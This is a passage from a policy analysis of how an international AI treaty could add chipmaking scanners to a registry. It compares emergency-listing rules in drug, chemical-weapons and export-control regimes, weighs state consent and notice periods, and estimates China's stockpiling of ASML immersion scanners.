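The United Nations drug conventions have a process closer to emergency listing. A government that learns of a dangerous new drug can notify the UN Secretary-General. The World Health Organization (WHO) then assesses the drug, and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, decides whether to add it to a schedule.

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 allows control of a new substance to begin before the WHO has finished assessing it. Once a government has notified the substance, each party must consider applying the controls for Schedule I drugs to it. The Commission can also order all parties to apply those controls provisionally, and no legislature has to approve the order. The order has no fixed expiry date and lasts until the Commission makes a final decision.

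A party to the convention has 90 days to ask the UN's Economic and Social Council to review the Commission's final decision to schedule a drug, but the decision stays in force during the review. Under that rule, Russia's objection to the Novichok entries in the chemical weapons treaty would not have delayed them.

The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, which covers drugs such as LSD and amphetamines, has a weaker provision for emergencies. Parties have to consider provisional control when the evidence suggests a drug belongs in one of the two strictest schedules, but the Commission can't order it. A final listing requires the votes of two-thirds of the Commission's members and becomes fully effective 180 days after the parties receive notice.

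A dispute over ketamine, an anaesthetic that people also take recreationally, tested this arrangement. In 2014 China asked for it to be placed in Schedule I, the strictest schedule of the 1971 convention. The WHO advised against any international control because poorer countries depend on the drug for surgery. China later asked for the mildest schedule instead, and in March 2015 the Commission put off the decision. Throughout, each government could decide for itself whether to control ketamine at home. Critics of delegation tend to overlook that a body of experts can hold a listing back, as the WHO did here. An expert body on scanners might do the same if a proposed entry would burden ordinary chip production.

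National law offers a clearer example of a listing with an expiry date. On 6 February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration placed all substances related to fentanyl, a powerful opioid, in its strictest schedule for two years. It defined them by chemical structure, so the order covered variants that nobody had yet made. Congress extended the order repeatedly and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it was first issued. Legislators had to return to the subject each time the order was due to expire, but they mostly renewed it for another short period.

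### A machine reported the day after the meeting

Suppose an annual meeting closes on day 0, and on day 1 a credible report describes an electron projection machine that no entry covers. A government or technical body submits a complete text the same day. Every official then acts as fast as the rules allow, but nobody calls a special session. The next annual meeting is on day 365.

| Rule | Earliest effect | What an opponent can do |
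|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar consensus | Day 365, then national law | Block it |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Day 271 | Send it to the Conference, so day 545 |
| Montreal adjustment | Not available for a new class | – |
| Montreal amendment at Kigali's pace | Day 1,173, for states that ratify | Decline to ratify |
| 1961 drug convention, provisional order | Day 365 | Try to outvote it |
| 1971 drug convention | Day 545 | Try to outvote it, or opt out of some duties |
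| Web version, as a definition | Day 1, or day 2 after a vote | Try to outvote it |
| Web version, as an annex | Day 365 | Try to outvote it |
| Web version, 90-day rule | Day 91 | Reject it |
| November 2025 paper, as a definition | Day 1 | Veto it, if on the Council |
| 30-day power, if extended to equipment | Day 1, lapsing on day 31 | Refuse to confirm it |

The figure for the chemical weapons rule is the sum of the 90-day objection period and the normal 180 days before a change takes effect, with no time allowed for the Director-General or the Council. If the machine had fallen within a listed class, the Montreal parties could have adopted an adjustment on day 365, and it would have taken effect about six months later.

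In this example, the 1961 convention is slower than its reputation suggests because the power to order provisional control belongs to a commission that has to meet. (The real Commission normally meets more than once a year, so the wait would be shorter.) Provisional control saves the time the WHO needs for its assessment, and a government can apply controls at home from day 1, but the order still has to wait for a meeting. To avoid that wait, a treaty has to give the power to someone who is always in office, as MIRI's proposal does with its Director-General.

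The first days in the table also make the drafts look better than they are, because they assume that the report is true and detailed enough to write an entry from. Early reports can be as unreliable as the Dongguan rumour about a Chinese EUV machine, so a technical body that listed a machine on day 1 would sometimes list one that didn't exist. In a registry that mistake does little harm, since a state with no such machine has nothing to declare. A vaguely worded entry would cause more trouble, because holders of different equipment might have to work out whether it covered them.

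The table also shows that an emergency power achieves little on its own when the state concerned has a veto. If the machine were Chinese and China refused to confirm the entry, the registry would cover the machine for only 30 days.

### Consent

The usual principle in international law is that a treaty binds the states that agree to it. A listing by a technical body would create duties for a state whose legislature had never voted on them, and for scanners the burden might fall on one state alone. The drafters' notes to the web version acknowledge the problem. World leaders may hesitate to give technical experts so much power, and the experts may not trust politicians to settle technical questions or keep up with the technology.

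Supporters of delegation reply that a state consents to the procedure when it ratifies the treaty. This argument is convincing for Montreal adjustments, because a government can read the list of substances and estimate the worst a vote could do to its industry. It is less convincing for an open-ended power over chipmaking equipment, since no government ratifying the treaty could know which machines would exist in 15 years or who would build them.

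Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines the related question of who should decide when limits on AI training may be relaxed. One option is a council of experts. Finke expects signatories to disagree with such a council, because they might weigh unemployment against catastrophic risks differently, or be more or less cautious overall. They would then see its judgments as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join. Finke recommends that a new organisation propose the conditions for relaxing the limits and that the parties have to agree to them. If unanimity looks unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group of signatories whose agreement is enough.

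Finke's argument is weaker for a list of machines. Whether AI development has become safe enough to resume depends on values as well as evidence, but measurement can settle whether a machine prints features below 45 nm. Finke also notes that an expert council could be limited to judging specific questions the signatories had chosen. People would still disagree about the earlier decisions of whether 45 nm was the right limit and whether a method unlike any on the list belonged there.

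Domestic courts can raise the same objection. In 2006 a US federal appeals court heard a case about exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide that the Montreal Protocol controls. The parties to the protocol had agreed on details of the exemptions after the United States ratified it. The court held that the parties' decision was a political commitment and not law that American judges could enforce, partly because treating it as law would have raised doubts about whether Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. The ruling concerned ordinary decisions, which the protocol does not make binding as explicitly as it does adjustments. Drafters who want a technical body's entries to count in American courts would therefore need to provide for this expressly in the treaty, which might still face a challenge.

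Drafters have offered several safeguards, and they differ in how well they would work for a registry.

An expiry date limits how long a state must live with a duty that it hasn't accepted. Finke points out two weaknesses of fixed time limits in AI agreements. Developers who expect a limit to lapse can prepare for that day, and lobbyists can target the renewal decision. Both weaknesses would apply to a provisional scanner entry. For example, a holder who expected the entry to lapse after 30 days could stall until then. An expiry date also gives less protection in a registry than in drug control. When a temporary drug listing ends, sellers can resume selling, but a state that has declared where its new scanner is can't take that information back. To address this, the holder could lodge a sealed declaration, which the technical body would open only if the parties confirmed the entry.

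A veto gives a state the strongest protection, but the November 2025 paper gives one only to the United States and China. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan would have at least as much to lose from rules on chipmaking equipment, and their remaining protection would be to leave. Scher and colleagues allow withdrawal on 12 months' notice, but a state that withdraws must hand over or disable its chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment. A country whose economy depends on making scanners or chips could hardly use withdrawal to withhold consent. Finke would allow withdrawal after four months, on the assumption that some state outside the agreement could otherwise catch up.

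Limits on what may be changed seem the most promising safeguard, because a state can judge them before it ratifies. Montreal confines votes to listed substances, and MIRI confines its emergency power to three subjects. The web version's notes also suggest different procedures for different definitions, depending on how important each one is and how quickly technology might overtake it. Under that approach, a scanner list would get an intermediate procedure, since its entries have large effects but the machines take months to have an impact. The limits could also apply to duties. For example, a provisional entry might require holders only to declare a machine, with no inspections until the parties had confirmed the entry.

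The 1971 drug convention has another safeguard that could suit a state with a domestic scanner industry. A party that can't fully apply a new listing because of exceptional circumstances may say so within 180 days. It is then exempt from some duties but must still apply minimum controls, including licensing and record-keeping. A similar clause in a scanner treaty would let a reluctant state refuse inspections of a newly listed machine but still require it to report the machine, so the other parties would know it existed.

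Any estimate of how much delegation the leading states would accept is a guess. In September 2026, 20 countries and the European Union endorsed a non-binding statement asking UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. The United States and China didn't sign it, according to the Indian Express opinion column *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*.

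## Putting a change into effect

After a machine is added to the list, governments have to learn of the change, write it into their own law and collect information from holders whose machines were lawful and unregistered the day before. Inspectors need that information to find the machines. The chemical weapons treaty is the best-documented example, because the OPCW's staff had to work out these steps for the first time after the parties listed the Novichok agents in 2019.

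### First declarations of newly listed chemicals

The convention has no rules for declaring chemicals added to its lists later. It requires a state to declare existing sites within 30 days of the convention taking effect there, and by 2020 that deadline was two decades past for many parties. The OPCW's staff adapted other deadlines to fill the gap and published them in January 2020 in *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections*.

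| Date | Days after notice | Event or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2019 | 0 | Director-General notifies the parties |
| 7 June 2020 | 180 | Entries take effect; states must report transfers of the new chemicals |
| 2 October 2020 | 297 | States declare existing sites and their plans for 2021 |
| 31 March 2021 | 477 | States report activity from 7 June to 31 December 2020 |

The October deadline is the ordinary date for reporting the next year's plans. It fell 717 days after three governments had proposed the listing.

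Governments declared three kinds of site: one small production facility per state, one facility for work on protection against chemical weapons, and any research, medical or pharmaceutical sites. A declared laboratory that was already working with a Novichok agent could carry on, and its government had to amend the declaration by 2 October only if details such as the location or equipment had changed. An undeclared laboratory doing the same work needed a full declaration by the same date, followed by an agreement with the OPCW on inspections and a first inspection "as soon as possible". A new laboratory that hadn't yet started work had to give 180 days' notice.

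Read strictly, these deadlines gave new laboratories a reason to start early. A laboratory that began on 1 June 2020 could wait until October to report, while one that planned to begin on 8 June should have declared itself by 11 December 2019, the day after the Director-General's notice. Probably nobody rushed into nerve-agent research for that reason, but a fab might well switch on a scanner a week early to put off reporting it for several months.

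The guidance covers sites and activities, not stored chemicals. States didn't have to report any work with the new chemicals before 7 June 2020, and the October duty to declare an existing site applied only if the state intended to continue the work in 2021. The general ban already required states to declare stocks made as weapons. A scanner registry would need to cover holdings directly, because if the duty depended on planned use, a fab could avoid declaring a machine by switching it off before the deadline and restarting it afterwards.

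Inspectors who found unreported work with the new chemicals before the March 2021 deadline noted it for future monitoring, with no legal consequences. After the deadline, they recorded an omission as an issue in the inspection report and kept the file open until the state corrected its declaration. A similar grace period would do little harm to a scanner registry, since inspectors who have seen a machine know where it is even if the state has not declared it correctly.

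### How long national law takes

The OPCW's staff reminded governments that they would have to review their own laws and offered to help. Canada, which had co-sponsored the listing, seems to have finished late. The Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes entered into force for Canada, 243 days after they took effect for every party under the convention.

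The Canadian text gives no reason for the later date, and the convention doesn't let a party choose its own date. The later date probably marks the end of a domestic procedure. A treaty doesn't by itself change the law that applies to people and companies in Canada, so the government normally has to amend a statute or regulation before it can enforce a new duty. If that is what happened, Canada owed the other parties declarations for eight months before it had changed its own law.

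The English version of the published text also still calls the first Novichok family "phosphoramidic" fluorides, an error that the OPCW's staff corrected in December 2019. The French version names the family correctly. An error in a treaty's annex can therefore survive in national copies for years after the treaty body has fixed it.

Export-control lists show longer delays:

| Change agreed | Carried out by | Approximate delay |
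|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2005 | United States, August 2014 | 9 years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, December 2009 | United States, August 2014 | 4 years 8 months |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2013 | United States, August 2014 | 1 year |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2019 | United States, August 2023 | 4 years |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2022 | United States, August 2023 | 1 year |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, March 2024 | EU, November 2025 | 20 months |
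| Nuclear Suppliers Group, July 2024 | EU, November 2025 | 16 months |
| Wassenaar Arrangement, December 2024 | EU, November 2025 | 11 months |

The EU dates come from the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, which shows which version of each group's list the update incorporated. The EU normally updates its own list once a year, so the wait depends mostly on when in that cycle a group makes its decision. (The Missile Technology Control Regime is a group of states that coordinate controls on missile equipment.)

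The American delays are less regular. The rule of August 2014 (summary reproduced in Visual Compliance, 2014) implemented decisions from four different years. The 2005 decision partly concerned a factor that officials must weigh when they review licence applications, so the nine-year delay didn't simply leave a list of machines uncontrolled. Delay also kept some controls in place longer than necessary. The same rule recognised seven countries, including Mexico and Croatia, as members of the suppliers' group and dropped the licence requirement for certain exports to them.

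The 2023 rule fixed a more serious mismatch. According to Mondaq, the American entries for two kinds of machine tool that make centrifuge rotors had covered diameters of 75 to 400 mm, although the suppliers' group had already adopted a wider range for the centrifuges. BIS raised the upper limit to 650 mm. A chipmaking list with separate entries for scanners, lenses and resist-coating machines could develop the same mismatch if governments updated only the scanner entry.

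These American delays broke no treaty, because the suppliers' guidelines aren't legally binding. Under a binding annex, a government that couldn't yet compel its companies to report would have to file an incomplete declaration or none. The treaty could require each country, before joining, to give its officials a general power to collect information about any machine on the list. Countries would then need no new legislation for each entry, though they might still argue about what an entry covered.

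### Tracing the 13 billion dollars

Slow procedures also give buyers time to act. In October 2026, IO+ reported, drawing on the Dutch newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad, that Chinese manufacturers had bought over $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026. The figure appears to come from a September 2026 report by the Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), a Washington think tank that wants to ban sales of immersion scanners to China.

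The original estimate is narrower than the newspaper version. According to Tom's Hardware's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking*, CTS estimated that Chinese chipmakers bought about 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and another 89 in 2025, for more than $13 billion in total. It therefore covers two calendar years and one family of immersion scanner. "Early 2026" probably comes from a different CTS figure, the 343 immersion scanners that Chinese chipmakers had imported since 2012. (ASML has never sold a machine called exactly "NXT:1980i", and the estimate probably combines the 1980Di and the faster 1980Fi.)

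The $13 billion figure is consistent with the number of machines multiplied by a likely price. Nicholas Brown, one of the report's two authors, gave a range of $60–80 million per machine in ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. At those prices, 179 machines would cost $10.7–14.3 billion, and a total of $13 billion implies about $73 million each. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody can reconstruct the number of machines from ASML's published accounts, which show only that it is plausible.

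Fedasiuk and Torres of the American Enterprise Institute estimate about 90 machines for 2024, worth $5–7 billion. They derived the number from China's 70% share of ASML's immersion sales, so it may not be independent confirmation. According to Space War, a House committee's investigation put China's share at 26% in 2022 and 70% in 2024. CTS also uses 26% for 2022, so both estimates may rest on the committee's figures.

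### Stockpiling or ordinary expansion

A rough way to gauge stockpiling is to compare China's purchases with what it would have bought at its earlier share of sales. At 26% of the 260 immersion scanners that ASML sold in 2024 and 2025, Chinese buyers would have bought about 68. They bought an estimated 179, or about 111 more, and the extra machines were worth some $8 billion. Some of that increase would have happened without any controls, so 111 is better read as a ceiling on stockpiling than as an estimate.

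ASML has offered two ordinary explanations for its high sales to China. It attributed part of the high shipments in 2024 to older orders delayed by supply shortages, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (*美智库指中国加速囤积光刻机 吁全面禁售浸没式DUV设备*, 2026). In October 2026 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said that Chinese demand remained strong and that continued fab construction should support it in 2027 and beyond (Global Times' *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML benefits from these sales and has a reason not to describe them as a rush to buy before the rules change, but new fabs do need scanners.

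The timing of China's purchases of chipmaking tools in 2023 suggests that fear of export controls played a part. The Netherlands announced that year that exporting its more advanced immersion scanners would require a licence, and the requirement took effect in September. China's share of ASML's system sales rose from 24% in the second quarter to 46% in the third, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025*. But some of those deliveries must have come from orders placed well before the announcement, because ASML was still working through its backlog.

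The figures for 2024 and 2025 are harder to interpret. Purchases of the NXT:1980i hardly changed in 2025, though they should have dropped sharply if buyers had simply been racing to beat the Dutch licence requirement of September 2024. The reason is that the Dutch government kept approving exports case by case, without publishing its criteria, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Going by the CTS figures, the two-year window that Fedasiuk and Torres describe stayed open for at least another year. Buyers may have been preparing for a stricter ban, equipping new fabs, or both.

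China's share of all ASML system sales fell from 41% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, then to 19% and 14% in the first two quarters of 2026, but this may not mark the end of a stockpiling boom. CTS puts China's share of immersion shipments at 60–70% from early 2024 through the first quarter of 2026, so much of the decline in the overall share may reflect ASML selling more of its other machines elsewhere, including EUV scanners, which Chinese firms can't buy.

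The surge in 2023 was probably partly stockpiling, and purchases over the next two years were a mix of stockpiling and buying for use, in unknown proportions. Evidence of use would help more than further sales figures, because ASML's accounts don't show whether a scanner is in production or in storage. According to Tom's Hardware, outsiders don't know how many of the advanced immersion machines in China are running. A registry of when each machine was installed and when it first processed wafers could resolve much of this uncertainty.

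### Fair notice and early effect

At sales of 90 scanners a year, the chemical weapons treaty's 180-day notice period would let about 44 more reach Chinese fabs before a sales ban took effect. The EU's eleven-month delay would allow about 80, and the 150 days that the original MATCH Act offered allies would allow about 37. These figures are rough, but export controls can't recover machines that have already been delivered.

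A shorter notice period shifts the burden to buyers and sellers. By January 2024 the Dutch authorities had revoked licences for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, according to Asia Times. CTS counts 28 scanners more advanced than the NXT:1980i in Chinese-owned fabs, against about 270 of the 1980i family. Early controls probably explain part of the difference, though the newer models had also been on the market for less time. Notice protects companies that signed contracts in good faith, and governments need the time to change their laws.

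A registry can largely avoid this choice, since people who bought early would still have to declare their machines. But holders could use the notice period for other purposes, such as exporting a machine to a country outside the treaty. CTS warns that Chinese companies could move complete scanners or key parts from permitted fabs to restricted ones, or send half-finished wafers between fabs so that each does some of the steps. Moving scanners or parts would also defeat a registry that recorded only where each machine was on the day the entry took effect.

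To stop holders from avoiding declaration by selling machines before a new entry takes effect, the treaty should require them to declare what they held when the entry was proposed. Suppose that the parties circulate a proposal on 1 March and the entry takes effect on 1 September. Holders would have until 1 December to list the machines they held on 1 March and explain where any of them had gone since, so a scanner sold in June would still have to be declared.

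In 2020, the OPCW didn't require reports on activity before the entries took effect, since its reporting period began that day. Such a duty might have been hard to meet, because a laboratory may have used up its chemicals and kept poor records. Scanner owners have invoices, serial numbers and service histories, but they could still object to a duty that reaches back before the entry was law. Their objection would be fair if the treaty punished them for having bought or sold the machine, but much weaker if it only required them to account for it.

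If listing a machine also restricted its transfer, reporting alone wouldn't be enough, because buyers would again have a reason to rush purchases before the decision. The parties could suspend transfers between the proposal and the decision. That would let any state halt a competitor's sales for months by proposing an entry, so the parties would probably want the expert body to support the proposal before the suspension began.

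### Taking machines off the list

Items also have to come off the list, or holders will spend time reporting machines that no longer matter. In November 2025, the EU updated its control list to incorporate the Wassenaar list of 5 December 2024. The update deleted one of the tests for whether an unmanned submersible vehicle is controlled, a wireless optical link with a range of more than 1,000 metres. The EU summary gives no reason for the deletion. A vehicle that met only that test stayed on the EU list for 345 days after the date of the new Wassenaar list. The underwater vision equipment that the 2025 plenary released from control also stayed on the EU list for almost a year. Relaxations take as long as new controls to reach national law, even though nobody needs time to prepare for them. A treaty could let removals take effect at once.

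An item can also leave one list because it has moved to another. In August 2023 the United States deleted entry 1B229, on parts for columns used to make heavy water, from its Commerce Department list. The suppliers' group had moved those parts to its trigger list, and the Department of Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission control exports of trigger-list items, according to Mondaq. An exporter who checked only the Commerce list could have thought the parts were uncontrolled. For every entry it removes, a scanner registry should publish which other list, if any, now covers the item.

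If the parties removed a class of scanner from the list, they would have good reasons to keep its records, because old scanners stay in use and change hands. Tom's Hardware reports that the NXT:1980Di is readily available second-hand. If the parties later restored the entry, inspectors could use the old records to decide where to begin. The records could also help inspectors trace second-hand parts in domestically built machines.

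The CTS count is uncertain without such records. Its 343 machines are those imported since 2012, excluding imports by foreign-owned fabs in China, and it does not subtract scanners that owners have since scrapped or exported. The true number in Chinese-owned fabs could therefore be lower, and outsiders cannot easily find out by how much.

Chipmakers would have reason to object to keeping records on machines removed from the list, because a record of every machine a company has owned reveals a good deal about its capacity. A state that had negotiated a removal might see the record-keeping as continued control. The parties could limit the archive to each machine's serial number, last holder and last declared location, seal it, and end routine reports and inspections. The holder would then have to report only if it sold, scrapped or upgraded the machine.
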